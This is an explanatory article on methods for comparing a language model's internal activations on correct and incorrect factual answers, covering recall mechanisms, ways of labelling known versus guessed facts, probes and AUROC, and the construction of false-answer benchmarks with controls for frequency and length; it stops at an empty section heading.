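# Comparing a language model's activations on correct and incorrect answers to factual questions

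## What is being compared, and how a model recalls a fact

When a language model completes the sentence "The capital of Tanzania is" with "Dodoma", it produces the fact from its parameters, the numbers fixed during training. Researchers who study this record the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing a particular text, and compare those for correct answers with those for incorrect ones. They hope to find neurons or other internal features that are active more often in one case than in the other. The hard part is interpreting such a difference, which could reflect a stored fact, the truth of the sentence, a familiar name, or confidence in a guess.

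Researchers in this field write facts as triples of subject, relation and object, such as (Tanzania, capital, Dodoma). Chen, Cao and colleagues (2023) used this example in *Journey to the Center of the Knowledge Neurons*, where they searched multilingual models for knowledge neurons, the neurons to which an attribution method assigns a large share of the probability of a correct answer. The example is useful because Dar es Salaam, the country's largest city and former capital, is a plausible wrong answer. Given "The capital of Tanzania is", a model may answer "Dodoma" or "Dar es Salaam". In a third case, a researcher feeds the model the whole sentence "The capital of Tanzania is Dar es Salaam", and the model has not answered anything.

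### Why a correct answer is not enough

The usual starting point is *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2019), which introduced LAMA, a benchmark of facts, most of them from the public database Wikidata. Each fact is turned into a sentence with a gap where the object belongs, and a model counts as knowing the fact if it fills the gap correctly. On the largest part of LAMA, 34,039 facts across 41 relations, the best model they tested (BERT-large) scored 32.3%. But always naming the most common object for each relation, regardless of the subject, scores 22.0%. That method scores only 1.8% on one-to-one relations such as "capital of", where BERT-large scores 74.5%. Even so, a model that named the biggest city it links with each country would get most capitals right, with exceptions such as Tanzania's.

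A model can also infer the answer from the subject's name. *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?* (Saynova, Hagström et al., 2024) uses the prompt "Astrid Lindgren was born in". A model that answers "Sweden" may have stored Lindgren's birthplace, or it may have learned only that people with Swedish-sounding names tend to come from Sweden. In the second case the answer is a guess in the sense used here, because the model has no stored link between this subject and this object and is right by luck.

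In *Multilingual LAMA*, Kassner, Dufter and Schütze (2021) translated LAMA's facts into 53 languages to make the mLAMA benchmark. They report that the English model BERT scores 38.5% on LAMA but 29.0% on a subset that leaves out easily guessed facts. When they queried their multilingual model in Italian, it tended to name Italy as the country of origin.

Whether a model recalls a fact also depends on how the question is worded. Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models*, wrote ParaRel, a set of 328 paraphrased templates for 38 relations. BERT-large gave the right object for 48.1% of facts with one standard wording, for 29.5% with every wording, and for 65.7% with at least one wording. Testing each fact with a single question can therefore miss facts that the model is able to produce, and can also count a fact as known when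 the model gets it right only with some wordings.

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced CounterFact, a dataset of 21,919 records that each pair a true object with a false one. Much of the early work on recall used the 1,209 records that GPT-2 XL completes correctly. Saynova and colleagues judged that 510 of these correct completions probably rest on surface cues, and that 365 concern subjects so obscure that the model is unlikely to have memorised them.

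Two other benchmarks use ordinary questions. *TriviaQA* (Joshi, Choi and colleagues, 2017) has 95,000 question-and-answer pairs written by trivia enthusiasts. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) has 817 questions that some people get wrong because of a common misconception, each with sets of true and false reference answers. The largest models of that time were generally the least truthful on it, as one would expect if models pick up popular falsehoods from their training text. So a wrong answer need not come from a gap in what the model has learned.

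All of this is visible only when someone varies the question or checks the subject's popularity. A recalled answer and a lucky guess look identical in a single output, which is the reason for looking at the activations.

### The parts of a transformer that matter here

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, 48 of them in GPT-2 XL. Each layer makes two additions to the vector at each token position:

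new vector = old vector + attention output + feed-forward output

This running vector is the residual stream. Each layer adds to it rather than replacing it, so information accumulates there for later layers to use. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a probability for every possible next token.

Attention moves information between positions. In models that generate text from left to right, a position can receive information only from itself and earlier positions. Each layer has several attention heads that work in parallel, and different heads can retrieve different information.

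The feed-forward part (many papers call it the MLP) works on one position at a time. It computes one number for each of its neurons from the incoming vector, then applies a nonlinear function that suppresses weak or negative values. Each neuron's resulting value, called its activation, multiplies a vector stored in the weights, and the layer adds the sum of these scaled vectors to the residual stream. *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features* (Beckmann, 2026) gives an idealised example in which "Michael" and "Jordan" occurring together activate a neuron whose stored vector contains "plays basketball" and "Chicago Bulls player", so the input triggers the recall of a fact held in the weights.

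A real neuron rarely represents just one feature, because models spread many features across the same neurons. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are one attempt to separate these features. An SAE is a small, separate network that rewrites an activation vector as a combination of a few active features, chosen from a much larger set. Its training penalises both error in rebuilding the original vector and the number of features in use. Each feature is called an SAE latent. *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) uses SAEs in which a latent's value is exactly zero unless it clears a learned threshold, so it is easy to tell whether the latent is on.

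### How a model recalls a fact

*Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) gives the standard account of recall, which has three steps. Early layers add information associated with the subject to the subject's representation. Attention carries information to the last position, where the model must produce the next token. Upper layers extract the object. In the Tanzania sentence, the vector at "Tanzania" would pick up associations with the country, and the vector at "is" would end up encoding Dodoma.

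To study the enrichment step, Geva and colleagues took the vector at the subject's last token and converted it into the 50 vocabulary tokens it most favoured. For "Iron Man", the tokens from GPT-2 included "Marvel", "Avenger" and "Stark". They checked how many of the 50 appeared in Wikipedia passages about the subject, and found that the share rose through the layers to nearly half. Switching off a run of early feed-forward sublayers cut this share by about 88%, while doing the same to attention sublayers cut it by less than 30%.

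To trace how information moves, they blocked the last position from attending to chosen earlier positions, a few layers at a time. Blocking the subject in the middle and upper layers lowered the probability of the answer by up to 60%. Blocking the other words, which express the relation, lowered it by 35% to 45% in earlier layers. The last position thus collects the relation first, then uses it to extract the answer from the enriched representation of the subject.

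Attention does much of the work of extracting the answer, as well as carrying information to the last position. In 68.2% of queries, at least one attention sublayer in GPT-2 wrote an update to the last position whose top token was the final answer, compared with 31.3% for feed-forward sublayers. Before an extraction, the answer ranked about 1,000th on average among the tokens favoured by the subject's vector, so attention selects the answer rather than just copying a token that was already prominent.

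Earlier, Meng and colleagues had concluded instead that middle feed-forward layers store the facts. They ran GPT-2 XL normally, then with noise added to the subject, then with the noise but with one internal state restored to its value from the normal run. The noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single state, at layer 15 on the subject's last token, recovered 8.7 points. Restoring the feed-forward outputs of ten consecutive layers at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring the attention outputs of ten consecutive layers recovered only 1.6. In both studies, the subject's last token mattered a great deal, which is why so many later experiments record activations at that position.

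Other models broadly fit this account, though the details vary. Ferrando and colleagues found a similar circuit in Google's Gemma 2 models. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) confirmed the role of early feed-forward layers in GPT-type models but found that attention matters more in models based on Qwen, a Chinese model family. A study limited to neurons in feed-forward layers could therefore miss much of the relevant activity in some models.

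Geva and colleagues studied only correct predictions, some of which were presumably lucky guesses. Saynova and colleagues repeated the blocking experiment separately for three kinds of prediction. Cutting off the subject lowered the answer's probability by about 80% for facts that GPT-2 XL had probably memorised and by about 40% for low-confidence guesses. It made little difference when the model relied on a surface cue and the name was invented. They also mixed the three kinds in roughly equal parts and reran the noise-and-restore test. The mixture reproduced the published pattern, although only about a third of it consisted of memorised facts. An average over correct answers can therefore look like recall even when the model produced most of them in other ways.

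Dar es Salaam was once the right answer, which adds a further complication. *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall* (2026) examined questions whose correct object depends on an added time expression. It found that possible objects compete both in the subject's representation and at the last position, and that the contributions from these two places are roughly additive.

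None of these steps checks whether the association is true. Beckmann notes that the mechanism retrieves whatever connection training left in the weights, and that this connection can be wrong. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that names Chicago as Barack Obama's birthplace. This is called an associated error because the link between Obama and Chicago is strong, and the model may reach the wrong answer by much the same route as it reaches a right one. If the model says that Brenda Johnston, about whom it has learned almost nothing, was born in Portland, the error is called unassociated because the answer hardly depends on the name.

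### Activation rates, probes and AUROC

The simplest measure in this work is the activation rate, which is the share of examples on which a neuron or latent's activation is above a stated threshold. For example, if a latent is above zero on 180 of 200 names the model can recall facts about and on 30 of 200 names it cannot, its activation rates are 90% and 15%. The measure ignores how strongly the latent activates.

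A probe is a small classifier trained on activations to predict a label. For example, a researcher saves the residual stream at the last token for 800 questions, marks each of the model's answers correct or incorrect, and fits a weighted sum of the saved numbers that predicts the mark. The researcher then tests the same weights on 200 new questions. A probe can detect a pattern spread over many neurons, none of which would stand out alone. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain the information, but the model may not use it.

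AUROC is the usual score for a probe. It is the chance that the probe scores a randomly chosen correct answer higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one. If a probe gives three correct answers 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two incorrect ones 0.6 and 0.2, the correct answer scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random guessing gives an AUROC of about 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. Plain accuracy can mislead when one class is much larger. In the data of Cheang and colleagues, the model LLaMA-3-8B answered 3,506 of 12,293 questions correctly, so a classifier that labeled every answer incorrect would be 71% accurate but have an AUROC of 0.5.

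### Two comparisons that are easy to confuse

Cheang and colleagues compare a model's own correct answers with its incorrect ones. In the part of their study on false facts, Chen and colleagues instead take a triple from mLAMA, replace the object with a random one from the same relation, and compare the model's activations when given the true object with its activations when given the false one. Researchers may describe either comparison as one of activations on "correct and incorrect answers", but the two designs hold different things constant.

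When the answers are the model's own, the correct and incorrect groups contain different facts about different subjects. The correct group will contain more famous people and places, because these appear more often in training data. A neuron that responds to famous names would then separate the groups even though it has nothing to do with correctness. When the answers are supplied, both groups contain the same subjects and relations, so they don't differ in how famous the subjects are. They still differ in the object, including its frequency, its length and how well it fits the rest of the sentence.

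The designs also differ in where activations can start to differ. A model that reads from left to right processes "The capital of Tanzania is" identically whether "Dodoma" or "Dar es Salaam" follows, so activations can differ only from the first token of the supplied answer onwards. (BERT-type models read in both directions, so a supplied answer can affect every position.) In comparisons of the model's own right and wrong answers, activations can differ much earlier, at the subject's name, before the model has written anything. The comparison of known and unknown names by Ferrando and colleagues is of this second kind, since they label names by how the model itself answers and record activations at the end of the name.

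The choice matters most when the model gets the fact wrong. If it strongly associates Tanzania's capital with Dar es Salaam instead of Dodoma, a neuron that responds when the text matches the model's prediction would be more active on the supplied wrong answer than on the correct one. On a benchmark where the model answers most questions correctly, the same neuron would appear to detect truth. A researcher who supplies the answers therefore still has to check which questions the model answers correctly on its own.

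## Sorting facts into known, unknown and guessed

Before comparing activations, a researcher has to decide which facts the model knows. Every study infers this from the model's answers using some rule, because the weights don't show it directly. A loose rule counts guesses as known facts, and a strict one throws away much of the data.

### One answer per question

The simplest rule checks a single answer to each question. Researchers usually take the greedy answer, which the model produces by choosing the most probable token at every step, so the same prompt always gives the same answer. *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (Orgad, Toker and colleagues, 2024) labelled greedy answers as right or wrong across ten datasets. *NeuroActiSep* (Derogar Odolou, Nazari and Salehi, 2026) did the same in two stages, first using string matching to look for an accepted answer in each response, then giving the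 unmatched responses to a second language model to judge. For 10,000 TriviaQA training questions, this marked 6,818 of Mistral-7B's answers as truthful and 2,812 as hallucinated. The study dropped the other 370, of which 193 were refusals and 177 received no label.

Under this rule, every lucky guess counts as knowledge. Greedy decoding also doesn't show how close the choice was. A model that puts 40% of its probability on Dodoma and 38% on Dar es Salaam will answer "Dodoma" every time. For their CounterFact data, Derogar Odolou and colleagues partly dealt with this by asking about each fact in several wordings and leaving out facts that the model got right in only some of them.

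### Mistakes in marking answers

String matching rejects right answers that are worded differently from the reference answer. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, read 100 answers that had failed an exact match. Ninety were wrong, six were paraphrases of the right answer, and four were more or less specific than the reference. For their question about where Benedict is located, the reference answer is "Hubbard County", so "Minnesota" would fail even though Hubbard County is in Minnesota. Mistakes like this put known facts in the incorrect group and make the two groups look more alike than they are.

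A language model is a better judge. *Inside-Out* (2025) reports that its judge was more than 99% accurate when checked against human labels, and Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, found one disagreement with human annotators in 300 answers. But most answers are easy to mark, so overall accuracy is a poor measure of how well a judge marks the hard ones. In one group of 135 answers about people's spouses that the *Inside-Out* judge had accepted, 129 were right.

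A judge can also follow its instructions perfectly and still not measure knowledge. Under the instructions Tan and colleagues used, "hedging and guessing are permissible" as long as the response contains the right answer and nothing that contradicts it. A response that names Barack Obama's daughters but expresses uncertainty gets the same label as one that names them without hedging.

Some questions have several true answers, and a reference list may contain only one. Gekhman and colleagues removed such questions, about 4% of their data. Answers that change over time, such as Tanzania's capital, cause a similar problem.

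Researchers must also decide how to classify refusals. If they count "I don't know" as incorrect, any neuron involved in refusing will look like a neuron for errors. Most studies therefore drop refusals, but this leaves only wrong answers to questions the model tried to answer. Dropping refusals can also remove a whole topic. When Ferrando and colleagues compared right and wrong answers from the chat model Gemma 2B IT, they had to leave out basketball players because the model refused nearly every question about them.

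### Labelling names instead of facts

For their main experiment, Ferrando and colleagues labelled names rather than single facts. They took basketball players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata and asked the model for several attributes of each. They labelled a name known if the model got at least two attributes right and unknown if it got all of them wrong. They discarded names with exactly one right answer, which removes many lucky guesses because the model is much more likely to guess one attribute correctly than two.

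The rule is stricter for some types of name than for others. The study lists three attributes for players (birthplace, birth date and teams) and six for films, including genre and duration. A model that knows nothing about a name but has a 10% chance of guessing each attribute correctly would get at least two right for about 3% of players and 11% of films. Some attributes, such as a song's genre or a city's country, are much easier to guess than that. Ferrando and colleagues wanted only a reasonable split, and they acknowledge that lucky guesses cause some wrong labels. Other labels are wrong because the model knows the name but fails to give the chosen attributes.

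A label for a name doesn't necessarily apply to every fact about it. A model can correctly give a film's director and cast but not its running time, and the film still counts as known.

### Ten answers out of ten

Another way to remove guesses is to ask the same question repeatedly. The model can draw each token at random according to its probability, instead of always taking the most probable one. A setting called temperature controls how much the answers vary. *H-Neurons* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) drew ten answers to each TriviaQA question at temperature 1, then kept 1,000 questions that the model answered correctly all ten times and 1,000 that it answered incorrectly all ten times, with no refusals.

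Requiring ten correct answers in a row is very effective at keeping unstable guesses out of the correct group. A model that picks at random among four candidates has about a one in a million chance of passing. Even a model that answers correctly half the time would pass on only about one question in 1,024.

The incorrect group, by contrast, can mix questions where the model is only guessing with questions where it consistently gives the same wrong answer. The rule, as Gao and colleagues describe it, requires ten wrong answers but doesn't require them to match. A model that picks a birthplace at random from 100 cities will be wrong all ten times for about 90% of people.

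The filter also doesn't remove default answers that the model repeats every time. Saynova and colleagues give the example of a model that completes "Adam Doe was born in" with "London", regardless of the person, because London often follows "was born in" in the training text. If the model does this for every unfamiliar name, it will be right all ten times for people born in London and wrong all ten times for everyone else. The model then behaves the same way in both groups, which differ only in where the people were born.

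Tan and colleagues call an error self-consistent if 15 sampled answers all have the same meaning as the greedy answer. They counted these errors in nine Qwen and Llama models on TriviaQA and on SciQ, a set of science questions. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. A growing share of errors will therefore pass a consistency filter as models improve. Tan and colleagues sampled at temperature 0.5, which produces less variety than the setting Gao and colleagues used, so some of the self-consistent errors would probably have varied with Gao and colleagues' setting.

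Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error, so these errors don't all come from misconceptions that every model picks up. Tan and colleagues don't settle what causes them. Some of the errors may be defaults like "London", and others may be associated errors.

To find defaults, a researcher has to change the subject and see whether the answer changes. Saynova and colleagues do this with invented names, which the model can't have memorised anything about. In their strictest category, exact recall, the answer must be correct and appear among the model's top three predictions for at least five paraphrases. The subject must also be popular enough on Wikipedia for memorisation to be likely, and neither the subject's name nor the wording alone can suggest the answer. Only 191 facts passed for GPT-2 XL and 580 for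 Llama 2 7B, which is a small sample for a search through hundreds of thousands of neurons.

### Graded categories

Gekhman and colleagues replaced the two-way split with four categories, in a scheme they call SliCK. For each type of question, they wrote ten prompts that each start with four solved examples. They collected one greedy answer and 16 sampled answers per prompt, or 170 answers per question. They applied the scheme to Google's PaLM 2-S model, using questions built from Wikidata triples.

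| Category | Rule | Share of questions |
|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | The greedy answer is right with all ten prompts | 24% |
| MaybeKnown | The greedy answer is right with some prompts | 23% |
| WeaklyKnown | The greedy answer is never right, but at least one sampled answer is | 17% |
| Unknown | No answer is right | 36% |

One MaybeKnown question asks for the capital of Toledo District, in Belize. The model gave the correct answer, "Punta Gorda", with some prompts and "Belmopan", the national capital, with others. A single greedy answer would have put this fact in either group, depending on the prompt.

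The Unknown category is mostly accurate. Gekhman and colleagues fine-tuned the model (trained it further on a smaller set of questions) and then tested it on separate ones. It never got more than 3.2% of the Unknown test questions right. This figure rose when they used fewer than ten prompts to assign the categories, so the extra prompts identified facts that the model could produce.

WeaklyKnown is harder to interpret. Gekhman and colleagues reason that a model that sometimes gives the right answer must have some association with the fact. But if a model has a 1% chance of guessing correctly on each sample, 160 samples will include at least one correct answer about 80% of the time. Their example is the question of what work Scott McGrew does. The greedy answers include "film director" and "actor", and the sampled answers include "musician" and, correctly, "journalist". The model may weakly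 associate McGrew with journalism, or it may just be guessing common occupations.

HighlyKnown has the same weakness as the ten-out-of-ten rule, because the model can give the same default answer to all ten prompts. Its mix of questions is also very uneven. The model's answers were HighlyKnown for 71% of questions about which country something was created in, but for only 5% of questions about where someone was born. Two relations about countries and one about capitals make up 72% of the HighlyKnown training questions and 6% of the Unknown ones. A neuron that responds to the words "which country" would therefore separate the two categories very well. Derogar Odolou and colleagues avoid this imbalance in their CounterFact data by pairing each truthful answer with a hallucinated one from the same relation.

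Later studies have reused the scheme with changes. *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack into a LoRA Adapter* (2025) drops WeaklyKnown and keeps three categories. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) uses 20 prompts and finds 46.6% of its facts HighlyKnown and 5.3% WeaklyKnown. In that study, ordinary fine-tuning lowered accuracy on HighlyKnown facts by about 13 percentage points, to roughly 80%, and accuracy on MaybeKnown facts fell considerably more. The grades therefore predict how much accuracy drops after fine-tuning, which would be surprising if they were mostly noise.

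Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, use a different test. They ask four questions about each fact, two in the usual direction and two reversed, and draw eight answers to each. They count a fact as known if more than half of the gradable answers to each question are right. The reversed questions help guard against counting default answers as knowledge. A model that always answers "London" gets some birthplaces right, but that habit won't help it name a person born in a given place. The test misses some real knowledge, since a model may recall a fact in only one direction, so Calderon and colleagues check separately whether a fact is stored at all.

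### Correcting a comparison for guessing

When some guesses remain in the correct group, it is still possible to estimate how much they distort a comparison. Multiple-choice questions are the easiest case. Suppose a model answers 70% of four-option questions correctly. Let k be the share of questions whose answers it knows, and suppose that it picks at random on the rest and is right a quarter of the time. Then

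k + (1 − k)/4 = 0.7, so k = 0.6

The model knows 60% of the answers and gets another 10% right by luck, so one in seven of its correct answers is a guess. With m options, the share it knows is k = (accuracy − 1/m) / (1 − 1/m). *None of the Others* (2025) uses this formula, which it calls Cohen's kappa, to compare tests with three and four options. *STEER-ME* (2025) instead gives one point for each right answer and subtracts 1/(m − 1) for each wrong one. The average score per question here is also 0.7 − 0.3/3 = 0.6.

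Now suppose a feature is active on 80% of the correct answers and 20% of the incorrect ones, and that lucky guesses activate it as often as errors do. For 1,000 questions, the numbers are:

| Group | Questions | Feature active | Activation rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | 600 | 540 | 90% |
| Guessed, right | 100 | 20 | 20% |
| Guessed, wrong | 300 | 60 | 20% |

The first two rows add up to the observed 560 out of 700, or 80%. The activation rate on known facts is 90%, so the separation score between known facts and guesses is 70 points, while the raw comparison shows 60. Including guesses among the correct answers lowers the score by one-seventh, which is exactly their share of those answers.

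This calculation rests on two assumptions. One is that the model guesses blindly, but it may be able to rule out some options. If it can always rule out two, half its guesses are right, and k falls to 0.4. The 1,000 questions then include 400 known answers and 300 lucky guesses. If 20% of those guesses activate the feature, they account for 60 of the 560 activations. The other 500 would have to come from only 400 known answers, which is impossible, so in this case at least one of the assumptions must be wrong.

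The options can also give the answer away. *Which of These Best Describes Multiple Choice Evaluation with LLMs?* (2025) points out that a model that beats chance when it sees only the options may be using such shortcuts. *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters* (2025) proposes comparing accuracy with and without the options, allowing for random guessing. If the model in the example answered only 50% of the questions correctly with no options shown, random guessing on the rest would raise its score to 62.5%. The remaining 7.5 points would have to come from something in the options.

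Wrong answers don't look random. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (Bradley, 2024) found that different models' errors on multiple-choice tests are correlated. Some errors may come from firm beliefs in a wrong option, in which case the model isn't guessing and can't be right by luck. If all 300 errors were of this kind, there would be no lucky guesses, k would be 0.7, and the activation rate on known facts would be the observed 80%.

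The other assumption is that lucky guesses activate the feature as often as errors do. This fails if, for example, the feature tracks confidence and the model is more confident in its lucky guesses because it has partly learned the answer. But with 100 lucky guesses, the rate on known facts would be 93% if none of them activated the feature and 77% if all of them did, so the true rate must lie between these if k is right.

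Most studies of neurons and facts use open questions, which have no fixed chance of a correct guess. Researchers have to estimate that chance from a baseline, such as always naming the relation's most common object. On the largest part of LAMA, this baseline scored 22.0% and BERT-large scored 32.3%. If BERT-large's accuracy on unknown facts matched the baseline's, about 13% of the facts were known and more than half of its correct answers were guesses. For one-to-one relations such as "capital of", where the baseline is rarely right, guesses make up under 1% of correct answers by the same calculation. The correction for guessing therefore has to be made separately for each relation.

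## Building a version of the benchmark with false answers

A model's right and wrong answers usually concern different facts, so many researchers supply the answers themselves. They copy a benchmark, replace each true answer with a false one or add a false one next to it, and compare the activations for the true and false answers. If the false answers are rarer, longer or more absurd than the true ones, a neuron that responds to any of these differences will look like it responds to falsehood.

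### Swapping the object

The simplest method changes only the object of a triple, as Chen and colleagues did when they randomly swapped objects in mLAMA. Meng and colleagues included false objects in CounterFact to test whether they could edit a model into producing them. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) explains that each CounterFact record also contains a paraphrase of the prompt. The paraphrase is also useful for comparing activations, since a difference that disappears when the wording changes probably has little to do with the fact.

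*The Geometry of Truth* (2023) turned CounterFact into a set of true and false statements. It kept the records that make complete sentences and included each sentence twice, once with the true object and once with the false one.

### Editing an answer or pairing it with a false one

Other researchers start from whole statements or answers. Azaria and Mitchell's widely used True-False dataset covers cities, inventions, chemical elements, animals, companies and scientific facts. Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues (2025) reproduced that work and describe how the dataset was built in *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* For the first five topics, Azaria and Mitchell replaced part of a true statement with a random wrong value, for example changing hydrogen's atomic number from 1 to 34. For scientific facts, they had ChatGPT write true and false sentences, which two people checked.

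*ReFACT* (Wang, Preiß et al., 2025) starts with answers that people wrote on Reddit's science forum, r/AskScience. A language model edited each answer by reversing a claim or replacing a term, such as "DNA" with "RNA". The finished benchmark has 1,001 pairs of original and edited answers. The original answers are 500 to 1,000 characters long and the error may be a single word, so activations averaged over a whole answer would mostly reflect text that both versions share. *ReFACT* marks the altered words, and a researcher can record activations there instead.

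TruthfulQA already lists false answers. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, gave the model each question followed by either a true or a false answer from the list. Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Truth Neurons*, put a true and a false answer in the same prompt, labelled A and B, and asked the model for the letter of the correct one. Where possible, the false answers matched the true ones in length and format. They then compared how much each neuron contributed to the probability of the right letter and of the wrong letter. Both measurements come from the same text, so a difference between them can't be due to the model reading different words. They randomized the order of the options so that a general preference for "A" wouldn't look like a preference for the truth.

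TriviaQA has no false answers, so Li and colleagues had GPT-4.1 write a plausible but wrong answer to each question.

### Inventing the subject

If a question is about something that doesn't exist, any definite answer is a guess that can't be right by luck. In a test set called NonExist, Gao and colleagues used such questions, including one about who manufactures the medicine "volor pri octacap".

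The method follows *HalluLens* (2025), a benchmark that invents names in two ways. For animals, plants, bacteria and medicines, it mixes words from real names and checks the results against a database of species or drugs. For businesses, events and products, it uses language models to generate names, then a web search to check that nothing by that name exists. Models often detect that a name they generated is fictional, so two models generate names and a third combines them.

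How the names are made affects whether a model treats them as real. GPT-4o treated 66% of the mixed names as real, but only 19% of the names that models invented. The topics also differ, so the naming method may not explain the whole gap. Still, a result from one kind of invented name may not hold for another.

A question about an invented subject has no true answer to compare with a false one. One option is to compare replies that give an answer with replies that decline to, but these differ in wording as well as in accuracy. If the question asks which company makes an invented medicine, for example, one reply names a company and the other says "I can't find any medicine by that name."

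The other option is to compare invented subjects with real ones, but the names alone may reveal the label. A reader who has never heard of any drug could still guess that "volor pri octacap" is made up. A researcher can test for this by training a classifier on simple properties of the name, such as its length, its letters and how common its tokens are. If the classifier separates real from invented names, differences in the activations could reflect the same properties. Combining first names and surnames from the list of real athletes helps, as does recombining words from real film titles. Each new name still needs a search, because mixing common names often produces the name of a real person.

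*The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, 2025) treats statements about invented things, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate," as a third class, neither true nor false. With only two classes, a researcher would have to label this statement false, and could then mistake a detector of unfamiliar names for one that detects falsehood.

### Choosing relations and answers

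A swap is safest when each subject has only one right answer. *Knowledge Graph Tuning* (2024) adds new records in the style of CounterFact. One gives Alan Turing's field of work as logic, with mechanical engineering as the false answer. That swap works, but a random draw from the same relation could have produced mathematics or computer science, which are also correct. Derogar Odolou and colleagues therefore kept only relations in which each subject has a single object, although many subjects may share it. They also dropped individual facts for which another answer might be right.

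Swapping the object can leave a statement true even in a suitable relation, because the new object may be a synonym, a broader term or a former answer. Wang and colleagues used a second model to filter out replacements that meant the same as the original, and then had people check every edit. In the final batch of 400, only 58% of the reversed claims and 57% of the replaced terms passed. Some of the failures were incoherent or implausible rather than true. The checkers agreed with one another about 73% of the time, so some labels remain doubtful even after careful human checking.

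True statements labelled false lower the separation score, just as lucky guesses among the correct answers do. If a tenth of the statements labelled false are true, a score of 70 points falls to 63. To find such errors, a researcher can sort the statements labelled false by the probability the model assigns them and check the most probable ones.

The false answer should also be the same type of thing as the true one. Servedio and colleagues criticise the True-False dataset for statements such as "The zebra uses flying for locomotion", to which almost any model would assign a low probability. Drawing the false answer from other answers to the same relation usually prevents this, but the answers to a relation such as "located in" can include cities, countries and continents.

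Relations differ in how many answers are possible. An element's standard state can only be solid, liquid or gas, while a city could be in any of nearly 200 countries. Reporting results for each relation separately shows whether the easy ones account for most of the difference.

### Frequency, length and the answer-only test

Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 cities, 200 of them in China and eight in each of 100 other countries. If each city's false country is picked at random from the 100 incorrect ones, about eight false statements will end in "China", compared with 200 true ones. A classifier that ignores the city and labels every statement ending in "China" true will be right on about 96% of those statements.

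*The Geometry of Truth* addresses this by drawing each false country in proportion to how often it appears in the true statements. In the example, about 161 false statements would then end in "China". The imbalance is much smaller, but 55% of the statements ending in "China" are still true, because no Chinese city can receive China as its false answer. Shuffling the true answers among the subjects removes the imbalance completely, because every answer then appears equally often in true and false statements. This works as long as no single answer accounts for more than half of the facts. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) makes its false pairs by shuffling.

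Answer length also matters, because a three-token answer gives a researcher three positions to record, and the later tokens are often easy to predict from the first, as "Ababa" is from "Addis". If false answers have more tokens on average, the activations averaged over each answer will differ between the classes for that reason alone. A full shuffle balances token counts and word frequencies, because both classes then contain the same answers. When shuffling isn't possible, the researcher has to count tokens with the model's tokenizer and choose false answers of matching length.

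The general test for such faults is an answer-only baseline. The researcher removes the questions and tries to tell true answers from false ones, either by using simple properties of the text or by training a probe on the activations the model produces when given each answer by itself. Accuracy should be close to 50% on a balanced set. With 100 test answers, chance alone can produce anything from about 40% to 60%, so a useful test needs several hundred.

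The original multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA fails this test. Li and colleagues cite Turner and Kurzeja's finding that a simple decision tree, a short series of yes-or-no rules, could reach 79.6% accuracy without looking at the questions. Li and colleagues therefore used a newer version with one true and one false answer per question. Any study that found "truth" in activations on the original answers needs to show that its method did better than the decision tree.

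A question-only baseline leaves out the answer. If every question appears once with a true answer and once with a false one, its accuracy is 50% by design. The baseline is informative when filtering has removed one of the answers to some questions, or when the labels come from the model's own answers and the correct and incorrect groups contain different questions. A high score then means that the subject or the relation is enough to predict the label.

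### Near and far distractors

A wrong answer can be tempting or obviously wrong, and researchers disagree about which to use. The usual measure is perplexity, which is low when a model finds a text predictable. For a text of N tokens,

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × the sum of the log probabilities of the tokens)

If a model gives the two tokens of a short text probabilities of 0.5 and 0.02, the perplexity is 10. A text whose tokens all had a probability of 0.1 would have the same perplexity.

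Servedio and colleagues use perplexity to find plausible wrong answers. For each true statement, they insert every alternative value from the dataset into the same sentence and measure the perplexity of each version under the model being studied. They then choose a false statement at random, with low-perplexity statements more likely to be picked. If the true statement isn't among the candidates with the lowest perplexity, they drop the fact, on the assumption that the model hasn't learned it. The cutoff is a fixed share of the candidates, so it scales with the number of possible answers for each relation.

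*A Glitch in the Matrix?* (2023) instead keeps only facts for which GPT-2 XL ranks the true object first, and then picks the false objects to which GPT-2 XL assigns the lowest probability. The paper studies conflicts between what the model has learned and a false claim in the prompt, so the claim must be one the model would be unlikely to produce on its own.

Far distractors are a poor choice for finding neurons that respond to truth, because the correct answers are also more predictable. If perplexity alone separates correct from incorrect answers, a high score for the activations adds little, since the activations could reflect only that a word was unexpected. Near distractors reduce this problem, but the most tempting wrong answer may be one the model has learned as true. It makes sense to use both kinds and report their results separately, because a feature that separates only far distractors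 from correct answers probably tracks how unexpected a word is.

### Balance and splits

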